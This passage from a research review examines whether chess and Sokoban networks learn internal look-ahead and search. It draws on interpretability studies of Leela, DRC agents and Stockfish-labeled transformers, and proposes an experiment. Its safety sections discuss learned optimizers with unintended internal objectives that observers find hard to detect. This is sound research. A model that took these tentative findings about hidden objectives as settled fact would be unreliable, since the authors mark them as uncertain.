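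These scores measure the network playing alone, but anyone following the design principle would use it with a search. Hamrick and colleagues did not test the more relevant combination, one-step targets with a full search in both training and evaluation. A related test suggests that this combination could be difficult to get working. They replaced the tree search of trained agents with a breadth-first search, which tries all moves in turn and uses the value network but not the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used an exact simulator of the task. In Sokoban, comparing the values of all the available moves gave much worse play than following the policy network with no search. The value network had learned mostly from moves that the policy favored, so its estimates for other moves were probably poor. A developer who drops the policy target would need to train the value network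 on a much wider range of moves.

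## What chess networks trained on search results compute internally

AlphaZero's loss trains a network to predict what a search will find, but doesn't determine how the network does so. Researchers have to examine a network's activations to learn whether it looks ahead or only recognizes patterns. Most of this work uses published networks from Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's design.

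In AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner says the research started from the question of how a network can play chess well with one forward pass per move and no search tree. The policy network he and his colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A bot using a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

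This network is a useful test of the design principle because its developers built it to work inside an external search. They also trained it to match the results of searches run by an earlier Leela model. It was therefore under much the same pressure to absorb the search as AlphaZero's network.

### Choosing the positions

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which looking ahead should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They discarded every puzzle in which a small 390,000-parameter network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, because simple rules of thumb might solve it. They also required the large network to give each of these moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

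In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The network receives only the board before the knight moves. If it looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook's move to h4, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that information.

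Leela's design makes this easier to check. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and it calculates a move's final score from the activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands.

### Three tests for look-ahead

Activation patching measures how much the output depends on one part of the network. The researchers run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works, for example because of an extra pawn. They then rerun the original puzzle, but overwrite the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the correct move becomes less likely, the overwritten activations contained information that the choice depended on. The researchers selected alterations that strongly affected the large network's choice but hardly affected the tiny network's,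 so the difference between the boards should involve tactics that simple rules miss.

They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. Overwriting the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, overwriting the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

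The order in which squares matter also fits look-ahead. The altered square has the largest effect in the early layers. The third move's landing square becomes important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square matters most near the end, where the network calculates the move's score.

Attention ablation tests how information travels between squares by setting chosen attention weights to zero. Leela is a transformer with 360 attention heads that carry this information, and each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In a head in layer 12, one weight controls how much information passes from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Removing that weight reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights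 together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the square it lands on. The network could still represent the third move, but had less access to what the piece could do next. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

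The last test was the probe mentioned in the first section, which found the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, was right only 15% of the time, which suggests that the first probe wasn't just working out the answer from the board by itself. The evidence that the network's choice depends on this information comes from patching and ablation, since a probe can show only that the information is present.

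Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead on the selected puzzles. There is a gap in the evidence for the opponent's move, because overwriting its landing square had no comparable effect. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's move lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece there. The proportion was 47% before filtering. Most of the effects are weaker in the puzzles where the two moves land on different squares.

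### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz applied the same methods to later moves and found that the fifth and seventh also affect the network's choice. The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the one about to be played. Its effect is small, and a probe finds it only slightly more often than a probe of a random network does, so Cruz considers it close to the limit.

Part of the network seems to work at different distances into a sequence of moves. The head in layer 12 responds to a pattern in which the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere. It carries information back from the last of these moves whether the pattern covers moves one to three or three to five, and in some puzzles five to seven. This suggests a reusable procedure more than a store of memorized sequences. But the head does little when the player's later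 move recaptures on the square where the opponent landed. It also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in those that don't.

These results concern a single line of play, but search also requires comparing alternatives. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and had a clear continuation for both. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all the conditions. Overwriting the third move's landing square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the network was using information about both lines.

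This doesn't require a separate step to compare the two lines. Move probabilities add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises its rival's probability. Cruz's result is better evidence that the network can look ahead along two lines in one pass, with each line contributing to the score of its own first move.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can interpret many of these features, such as one that marks the squares a bishop can reach. For each of the network's top two moves, the researchers listed the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. On average, only 7% of the features on either list were on both. When the network clearly preferred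 one move, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's list by an average of 67%, but those on the other move's list by only 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, but separate rules of thumb for different moves could produce the same pattern, particularly in a network that scores each move from its starting and destination squares.

Whether any of this counts as search depends on how the network evaluates its candidates. Every policy network scores all the legal moves and favors the one with the highest score, even if the scores come from simple pattern recognition. In Leela, some of the scores depend on what would happen several moves later, and in Cruz's puzzles this is true of two candidates at once. That meets a loose definition of search, though the search is shallow and covers few candidates.

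Monte Carlo tree search also tries different replies by the opponent and uses what it has found so far to decide which line to examine next. None of these experiments found either ability in the network, though puzzles with predictable replies are a poor test of whether it considers different ones. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

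BT4 can behave very differently from a procedure that checks each move's consequences. In one position, Lin and colleagues found that it gave a probability of 28.8% to an immediate checkmate, which a one-move search would have found, and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mating move's probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect.

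### Solutions that later layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network as Jenner's group. They read a choice of move from each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the remaining activations to the output. In a tournament between these partial networks, playing strength rose from about 350 Elo at the input to 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 for the full network.

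The later layers nevertheless lose some correct answers, including those to the 8,648 puzzles described in the previous section, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten". Of the solutions to these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3% of cases, the network instead chooses a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check.

The network has more than a dozen layers, so some will put the correct move first by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead. A probe recovered the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Patching detected look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test this way.

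They also tested whether the correct answer depended on look-ahead. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the backward connection in the layer-12 head removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised this to 44.4%, while similar cuts to other connections in the two heads removed the move from first place in only 7.5%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds because information about the third move can take other routes. The test does not establish how many of the forgotten solutions came from look-ahead.

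The researchers attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play that strengthens in the late layers. To test this, they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats by adding a fixed adjustment to the activations near the end of the network. They chose the adjustment's strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the adjusted network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The same adjustment recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Random adjustments helped much less.

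This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override. It is weaker evidence that the network had already worked out the recovered solutions, because with the adjustment it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so any push towards aggressive moves should help with them.

The network's value output raises a similar doubt. It uses the same layers as the policy, and in the forgotten puzzles it gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, which was lower than the chance of losing. A network that had established a forced win would presumably have given a higher estimate. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the estimate is low because the value output reflects how the network's own policy would continue, and this policy puts most of its probability on other moves. The correct move can therefore rank first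 in a middle layer without the network ever evaluating the position as won.

In puzzles that the full network solves, the second-to-last layer ranks the correct first move highest only 76.7% of the time, so the last layer is not generally harmful. The preference for safe moves probably helps in most games and fails in unusual positions where the winning move looks reckless.

### What external search recovers

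Leela's training search would put nearly all of its visits on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also measured how much search the engine needs to find these moves in normal play. For comparison, they ran the same search with move probabilities from the second-to-last layer and value estimates from the full network.

| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten puzzles, full network | Forgotten puzzles, second-to-last layer's policy | Solved puzzles, second-to-last layer's policy |
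|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Search recovers the forgotten moves because it evaluates the position again after trying them. Once the correct move is on the board, the network's average estimate of the player's winning chance rises from 21.6% to 75.6%, so the search visits that move more. But the search may not try the move often enough, because the network gives it a median probability of only 15.9%. When limited to eight positions, the search finds about 54% of the forgotten moves with the full network's policy and 75% with the policy from one layer earlier.

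The recovery also depends on the learned evaluator. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the training search ranked a wrong move above the correct one, usually because the network rated the position after the correct move as losing and the search stopped exploring it.

On the solved puzzles, a small outside search makes most of the last layer's contribution to the policy redundant, the kind of duplication examined with the toy model. Without search, replacing the final policy with the weaker one from the layer before lowers accuracy by 23 percentage points. With a search of 32 positions, it lowers accuracy by less than half a point. Training that scored the network and search together would have done little to reward the last layer's contribution on such positions. Leela's training still rewarded it because it scores the network's own move probabilities. The comparison covers only the first move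 of tactical puzzles, and a better policy may matter more in full games.

### From look-ahead to a hidden objective

Leela uses external search in both training and play, but this clearly did not keep look-ahead out of its network. It is less clear whether training on search results *caused* the look-ahead. Testing this would require comparing two networks with the same architecture and games, only one of which learned from visit counts, and none of these studies did so. Jenner and colleagues mention another chess network of similar design and strength that may also look ahead, but it learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which also come from search, so it isn't a search-free control. Agents trained on the puzzle game Sokoban have learned to plan without any outside search, which suggests that search targets are not necessary for learning to plan.

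It is also unclear how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solved but that were hard for a small network, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their causal experiments and those of Cruz and Sandmann all studied the same network. Sandmann's group found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, and Lin's group traced an example of look-ahead in BT4, but nobody has repeated the full set of causal tests across networks.

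The safety argument is mainly about learned optimizers. These experiments found representations of future moves, but no internal objective by which the network selects them. Its look-ahead helps it match the results of an earlier search. The forgotten puzzles show that the network does not consistently choose moves by their consequences, because it can give up a forced checkmate for a quiet move even when its own look-ahead supports the winning move.

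The preference for safety resembles an unintended objective because it shifts the output away from what the training search would have chosen. But a fixed adjustment to the activations weakens the preference, and nothing in the results suggests that the network searches for ways to be safe. In the forum post announcing the look-ahead result, Jenner called the result scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

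The override makes it harder to predict what a network will do from its internal mechanisms. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would expect Leela to play the winning sacrifice. Leela plays a quiet move instead, and an observer who saw only that move might conclude that the network had missed the sacrifice. The external search tree would not show whether it had, because the tree records the low probability that the network gave the correct move but not the computation behind it.

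## Planning in agents that never had an external planner

Researchers have studied what agents can learn without search results to imitate, most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

### The DRC agent

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent learned by trial and error from rewards, without a world model. The researchers did not use a planning program or search to choose its moves or label its training positions.

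The network is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its activations are laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network carries them from one move to the next as memory. Most later work uses a version that has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. This design suits a grid puzzle, but it doesn't specify a planning algorithm.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of the test levels. An agent that simulated future moves with a learned world model solved 84%, and two networks whose structure copied planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. Extra computation before acting also helped the DRC. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

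Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, such as handling new levels and making use of extra time. Later researchers examined the agents' activations.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either prediction can be "never". A probe that read only the 32 numbers one layer stores for a square did far better than one that read the board directly. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

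Bush and colleagues then watched these routes form. The network seemed to extend them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, working on several at once, which resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search. In some levels it began a direct route, which turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These observations come from individual examples, so they are weaker evidence than the paper's interventions.

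The researchers tested the interventions on levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Random patterns of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of cases. Redirecting a box instead of the agent succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% for random patterns. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the network apparently worked out the rest.

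The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. Copies tended to gain more from five extra steps of thinking when the probes could read their plans more accurately. In the trained agent, the plan became more accurate with each pass through the layers during those extra steps.

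Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also found that the agent sometimes gives itself time to think early in a level by walking in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plans are worse than usual when a loop begins and improve faster than usual during it. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops.

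Even so, the 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. It found a plan that changed over time, but no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared their values.

### How the network builds and rejects routes

In a later paper from the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a comparison of this kind. They studied the network's 96 channels, each a grid of activations with one number per square, and identified 59 as path channels, which store planned movements. If the plan is to push a box down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two.

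To test this, they erased what chosen channels remembered from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The number of channels erased doesn't explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. In another test, they edited the channels for box and agent movements to change the agent's next action. This worked 88.1% of the time.

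The network builds a route in several steps:

1. **Starting.** The boxes, the targets and the agent activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. **Extending.** Small grids of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, copy this activation to the next square along. Some continue in a straight line and others make a turn. The straight ones are stronger, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go on.
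3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along the route, which weakens the route and lets an alternative grow.
4. **Choosing.** Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

In one level, a route growing from the target ran into a wall, and the network backtracked and found another route. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. Another level had two equally good routes, and both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections that let the routes suppress each other.

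This comes close to search as defined here. The network generates several partial routes, strengthens or weakens them according to what they run into, and keeps the strongest. The weights also contain part of a world model, because the kernels encode where a push moves a box. The group trained four more networks from different random starting points and found similar channels and kernels in them.

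Taufeeque and colleagues say this evidence answers "in the affirmative" whether learned optimizers that act as agents exist. The evidence that the network searches internally is good, but the evidence that it represents an objective is weaker. The same activations serve as both the plan and its score, and the score does not match the training reward. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points per step, but the path activations don't account for a route's length. The network usually picks short routes because they connect to the target first. In one test, it was given two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. The mismatch between score and reward may also explain why the 2024 search for plan values failed, since that search looked for predicted reward.

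The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it illustrates the safety concern because nobody specified this scoring rule, and finding it took detailed work on a network of only 1.29 million parameters. Even after that work, the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

Evidence from other agents is more limited. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pacman. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that recurrent agents trained without a world model in an open-ended environment return to places where they found resources and explore where they are uncertain. Agents that plan with a model typically behave this way too, but behavior alone can't rule out simpler explanations.

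### Chess networks trained on a search engine's labels

Some chess networks play without tree search but learned from an engine that uses it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

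A short program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This is technically an external search one move deep, but it never examines the opponent's reply. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in that data, so memorized positions can't explain the result.

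Ruoss and colleagues measured how well the networks play but not how they choose moves. One of their tests, which varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters fixed, may be evidence of step-by-step computation. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four and 81.3% with sixteen, and it fell slightly with thirty-two. Extra layers would let a network run more steps of an internal search, but they also help with many tasks that don't involve search.

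The network also has trouble finishing games it is winning. The labels give every forced mate the same 100% chance of winning, and the network has no memory of its earlier moves, so it can switch between different ways of winning and sometimes draws. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish pick among the top moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. The DRC agent, by contrast, carries its plan from one move to the next.

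### Comparing the three cases

| | Leela | Stockfish-labeled network | DRC agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside search in training | Chooses moves and supplies targets | Supplies labels | None |
| Outside search in normal play | Tree search | One-move comparison, with Stockfish's help in won positions | None |
| Task | Chess | Chess | Sokoban |
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer | Recurrent network with a grid-shaped memory |
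| Evidence from activations | Look-ahead in selected puzzles | Not studied by Ruoss and colleagues | Plans that extend over many moves and affect behavior |

The DRC results support the claim that training can build a planner inside a network when a task rewards foresight and no external program supplies it. The argument for external search also claims that supplying a planner makes an internal one less likely. The DRC and Leela cases don't test this second claim, because Leela's training also rewarded the network for imitating its external planner.

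The DRC agent's plans are longer and better understood than Leela's, but this doesn't show that an external planner keeps search out of a network. A Sokoban level has fixed walls and no opponent, and the DRC's memory gives it a convenient place to store a route. Any of these differences could affect planning more than the presence of an external planner does.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a comparison that changes only the external search and then measures planning inside the network. Hamrick and colleagues didn't do this in their MuZero ablations. They kept at least a one-step search for the targets in every version, and they measured only scores.

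The closest design is in *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They trained AlphaZero-style networks on Go and on Gomoku, a game where players try to get five stones in a row. In some training runs, a hand-written program steered the tree search towards urgent moves, such as blocking a threat. They then tested each network with this help switched on or off.

Networks that trained with the program's help learned some of its behavior but still depended on it for most of their success. With the help switched off, they made the necessary defensive move 26.3% of the time in Gomoku, against 13.8% for networks that had trained without it. In Go, the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%. With the help switched on, all the tested networks made the move almost every time.

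The networks also absorbed only a narrow skill. In a separate Gomoku test, training with the strictest form of help gave an advantage of 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of threat but only 1.3 on new ones, which looks more like learned patterns than a general rule. This evidence has limits. The hand-written program recognizes threats but does not look ahead, every network still used a tree search, the Go networks were very weak players, and the study measured only behavior.

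A direct test could use the DRC network and Sokoban, because researchers already know how to measure its plans. Three copies would start with the same weights and train on the same levels:

- **No outside search.** The agent plays the move the network proposes, and training rewards the network for the result.
- **Search without imitation.** The network proposes several moves, and a tree search that knows the rules of Sokoban chooses among them. Training rewards proposals that help the whole system solve the level.
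- **Search with imitation.** This is the same system, but training also pushes the network to reproduce the search's visit counts, as in AlphaZero.

The second copy follows the design principle, and the existing evidence includes no network like it. After training, researchers would switch off the outside search and apply the same probes, interventions and thinking-time tests to all three networks. Under the toy model, the second network should plan less than the first if the two searches duplicate each other, about as much if their contributions add up, and more if they help each other. Comparing the second and third networks would show the effect of imitation.

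A search changes which positions the network sees as well as the targets it trains on. Li and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by training networks on every combination of guided or unguided positions and guided or unguided targets. Researchers would also need to compare the copies both at equal skill and after equal training, because a network that has learned little will show little planning whatever the reason.

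The same setup could test the toy model's prediction that adding a planner after an internal search has formed leaves that search in place. In the DRC network that Taufeeque and colleagues tracked through training, the mechanism for choosing between routes had formed by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total. Researchers could therefore add the tree search to some copies at the start of training and to others after 50 million steps.

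## How training compute, network size and tree search substitute for one another

A developer can make a game program stronger by training its network for longer, enlarging the network or giving the program more search during play. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had no trained network. It evaluated over 100 million positions a second using hand-written rules, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). At the other extreme, a policy network that plays without search has all its skill in its weights. Most modern programs are somewhere in between, and their balance of training and search depends largely on how much search a given amount of training can replace.

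### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, where the first player to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and all trained with a search of 64 nodes (positions in the tree) per move.

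With the search fixed at 64 nodes, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo until play was nearly perfect. Jones then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the tree had only one node. At that point the network evaluates the current position once and doesn't look at later ones.

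Suppose a network needs 225 nodes per move to reach a certain rating. At Jones's rate, a network of the same size would need 15 nodes after ten times as much training, and one node after a hundred times as much. The rate applies to compute, not nodes, so the number of nodes also depends on how the developer uses the extra training compute. If the first tenfold increase goes into a network that uses four times as much compute per node, a fifteenfold cut in compute per move would reduce the search to about four nodes.

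Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across every position the player might meet. The 2019 toy model has the same asymmetry, because only training spreads its bits over N instances.

But a developer trains a system once and runs search at every move, so the best mix depends on how many moves the system will play. Let T be the training compute, S the search compute per move and M the total number of moves. Jones's rate means that systems with the same value of T^1.18 × S are equally strong. For a given strength, the total compute, T + M × S, is lowest when T is about 1.18 times M × S. If M grows a hundredfold, the system that reaches the same strength with the least total compute uses about eight times as much training compute and a twelfth of the search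 per move. Heavy use therefore gives developers a reason to rely more on the network's weights and less on the search tree, which people can read.

Search during training also takes a lot of compute. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) adds tree search only after training, and estimates that using it throughout would have taken between about 100 days and many years on the same hardware. This gives developers a reason to leave search out of training, but the argument from incentives requires search during training.

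Equal playing strength doesn't show that the network searches internally, because better rules of thumb would give the same curve and Jones measured only ratings. Jones compares Hex to a game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. In both games, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that compute might give a player a larger pool of strategies, but says the match may be a coincidence. If the suggestion is right, the ratings would look the same whether a program found its strategies in training or during play.

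### Where the exchange rate changes

Jones's figure comes from one simple game on small boards. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) found that many scaling curves, plotted on logarithmic axes, consist of several straight segments with bends between them, so a rate measured on one segment may not hold on the next.

Making a network larger can even reduce its playing strength. With search fixed at 300 simulations per move, Neumann and Gros found that strength usually grew as a power of network size, but in Checkers and Oware, networks above a certain size played worse. In both games, many different matches lead to the same few endings, so late positions appear unusually often in training. The larger networks became more accurate on these positions and less accurate on early ones, which matter more.

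Braun measured how far search can make up for a smaller chess network. The smaller network was trained on games and search results saved from the larger network's training.

| Searches per move | Network with 6.32 million parameters | Network with 470,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 Elo | Not reported |
| 100 | 2,456 | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | Not reported |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
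| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The first 100 searches bring a large gain, but returns then diminish, and the last tenfold increase adds only 137 points. The smaller network needs 100,000 searches to come close to the larger one's performance with 1,000. The ratio was lower in a shallower test, where a similar small network needed about 850 searches to match its teacher's performance with 64.

In another of Braun's comparisons, more search widened the gap between networks. A small network trailed its larger teacher by 176 Elo when both used 25 searches, and by 258 when both used 250. The network guides every step of the search, so a better network gains more from each additional step. In the toy model's terms, the two contributions seem more complementary than redundant, although the larger network's advantage need not come from internal search.

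### AlphaGo Zero and Leela without their search

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, according to Silver and colleagues. Search still added 2,130 points, even though the network had trained to imitate it. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and was rated 3,144.

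The most recent figures for Leela are in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which tested BT4, a network with 191 million parameters and 15 layers. BT4 rates 2,374 when it plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, compared with 2,299 on the same scale for the largest Stockfish-labeled network. It rates 2,466 when a program has it evaluate the position after every legal move and plays the move with the best evaluation, which takes about 20 times as much compute.

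An older convolutional Leela network of similar size is rated 2,096 without search, 278 points below BT4. When Monroe and colleagues ran the full engine with each network, BT4's lead was 112 points when the older network had time for about 160,000 simulations per game, and 105 points with four times as long. Search apparently makes up for much of the older network's weakness, but quadrupling the search makes up for little more. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from separate tournaments and strong engines draw many of their games, which narrows the rating gaps between them.

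One possible reason networks are weak on their own is that they are trained to guide a search, not to play alone. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested this by training BT4 further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo. The run was short, at 2,000 steps, but it recovered very little of what search normally adds.

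### Stockfish and Leela

Stockfish and Leela divide the work between network and search very differently. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative already found. Its network scores positions but doesn't suggest moves. Most of the weights, tens of millions in recent versions, are in the first layer. A chess move changes few of that layer's inputs, so the program can update the layer's previous output instead of recalculating it. The remaining layers are few and small, so an ordinary processor can run them very quickly.

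Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to its release notes. Users on the chess site Lichess report about 9 to 19 million on home computers. Monroe and colleagues measured Leela at about 20,000 on a single high-end graphics processor, using the older convolutional network.

| | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search |
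| Network's output | A score for the position | Move probabilities and an expected result |
| Network's structure | A large first layer, mostly reused from one position to the next, then a few small layers | 191 million parameters in 15 transformer layers |
| Positions per second | 9 to 19 million on home computers, over 500 million on the best hardware | About 20,000 on one graphics processor |
| Training data | Hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network | Visit counts and results from self-play games with 600 nodes of search per move |

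The two designs reach similar strength. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish has won twelve seasons in a row of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading computer tournament. According to Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Leela scored 42.5 points out of 100 against Stockfish in the Season 28 final, which puts it only about 50 Elo behind. Leela has also beaten Stockfish in some of the championship's shorter events.

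Stockfish's small evaluator, however, depends on a large network for its training. According to the Stockfish 19 release notes, a strong Leela network rescored all of the evaluator's training positions. Leela's network learned from tree searches, so the small evaluator has indirectly learned some of what those searches found.

### The limit on sequential steps

The number of layers in a network also limits how much search it could do internally. Each layer can work on many squares or candidate moves at once, but a calculation that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. If each layer can extend a line of play by at most k moves, a network with L layers can extend it by at most k × L moves. An external program can keep extending the line for as long as it has time and memory.

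In Leela's convolutional networks, each square receives information only from its neighbors at each step. Information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1, in the opposite corner, as Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains. A transformer can connect the two squares in a single layer. Information then moves faster, but the network still has to work out one move before it can work out the reply.

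A network can take shortcuts on some problems. For example, to trace a fixed route on a small map, it can link each point to the one two steps ahead, then combine those links to jump four steps, then eight, doubling the distance with each layer. This doesn't work for chess in general because every move changes the board, and there are too many possible boards to link in advance.

Miłosz and colleagues measured how BT4's accuracy falls as forced checkmates get longer. Making one forward pass per move, it solves 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Accuracy falls partly because the network has to find more moves in a row. Dividing each figure by the previous one gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on the first move alone, which falls from about 99% for mates in two to 75% for mates in five.

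A limit on depth would produce this kind of decline but can't fully explain it, because the additional self-play training raised accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81% without adding any layers. Some failures at that length therefore came from what the network had learned, and the figures don't show where the limit lies.

The limit applies to working through a line step by step, but a network may be able to get the answer another way. In Go, a ladder is a chain of forced captures and escapes that can zigzag across the whole board. Beginners learn to follow ladders early, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A network doesn't have to follow every move if it learns to check whether a stone lies in the ladder's path.

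Short searches fit within the limit, as Leela's look-ahead suggests. Recurrent networks such as the DRC, and language models that write out their steps, can run longer searches because they carry results from one pass to the next.

### A small evaluator with a large tree

A developer who wanted to limit internal search could use an evaluator with very few layers and make up for the lost skill with a larger tree. Stockfish shows that this can work in chess without a loss of strength. Its network has few layers in which to work through a line of play, and the search program already does that job. The network's limited capacity for look-ahead is inferred from its structure, since no one seems to have tested the network for it.

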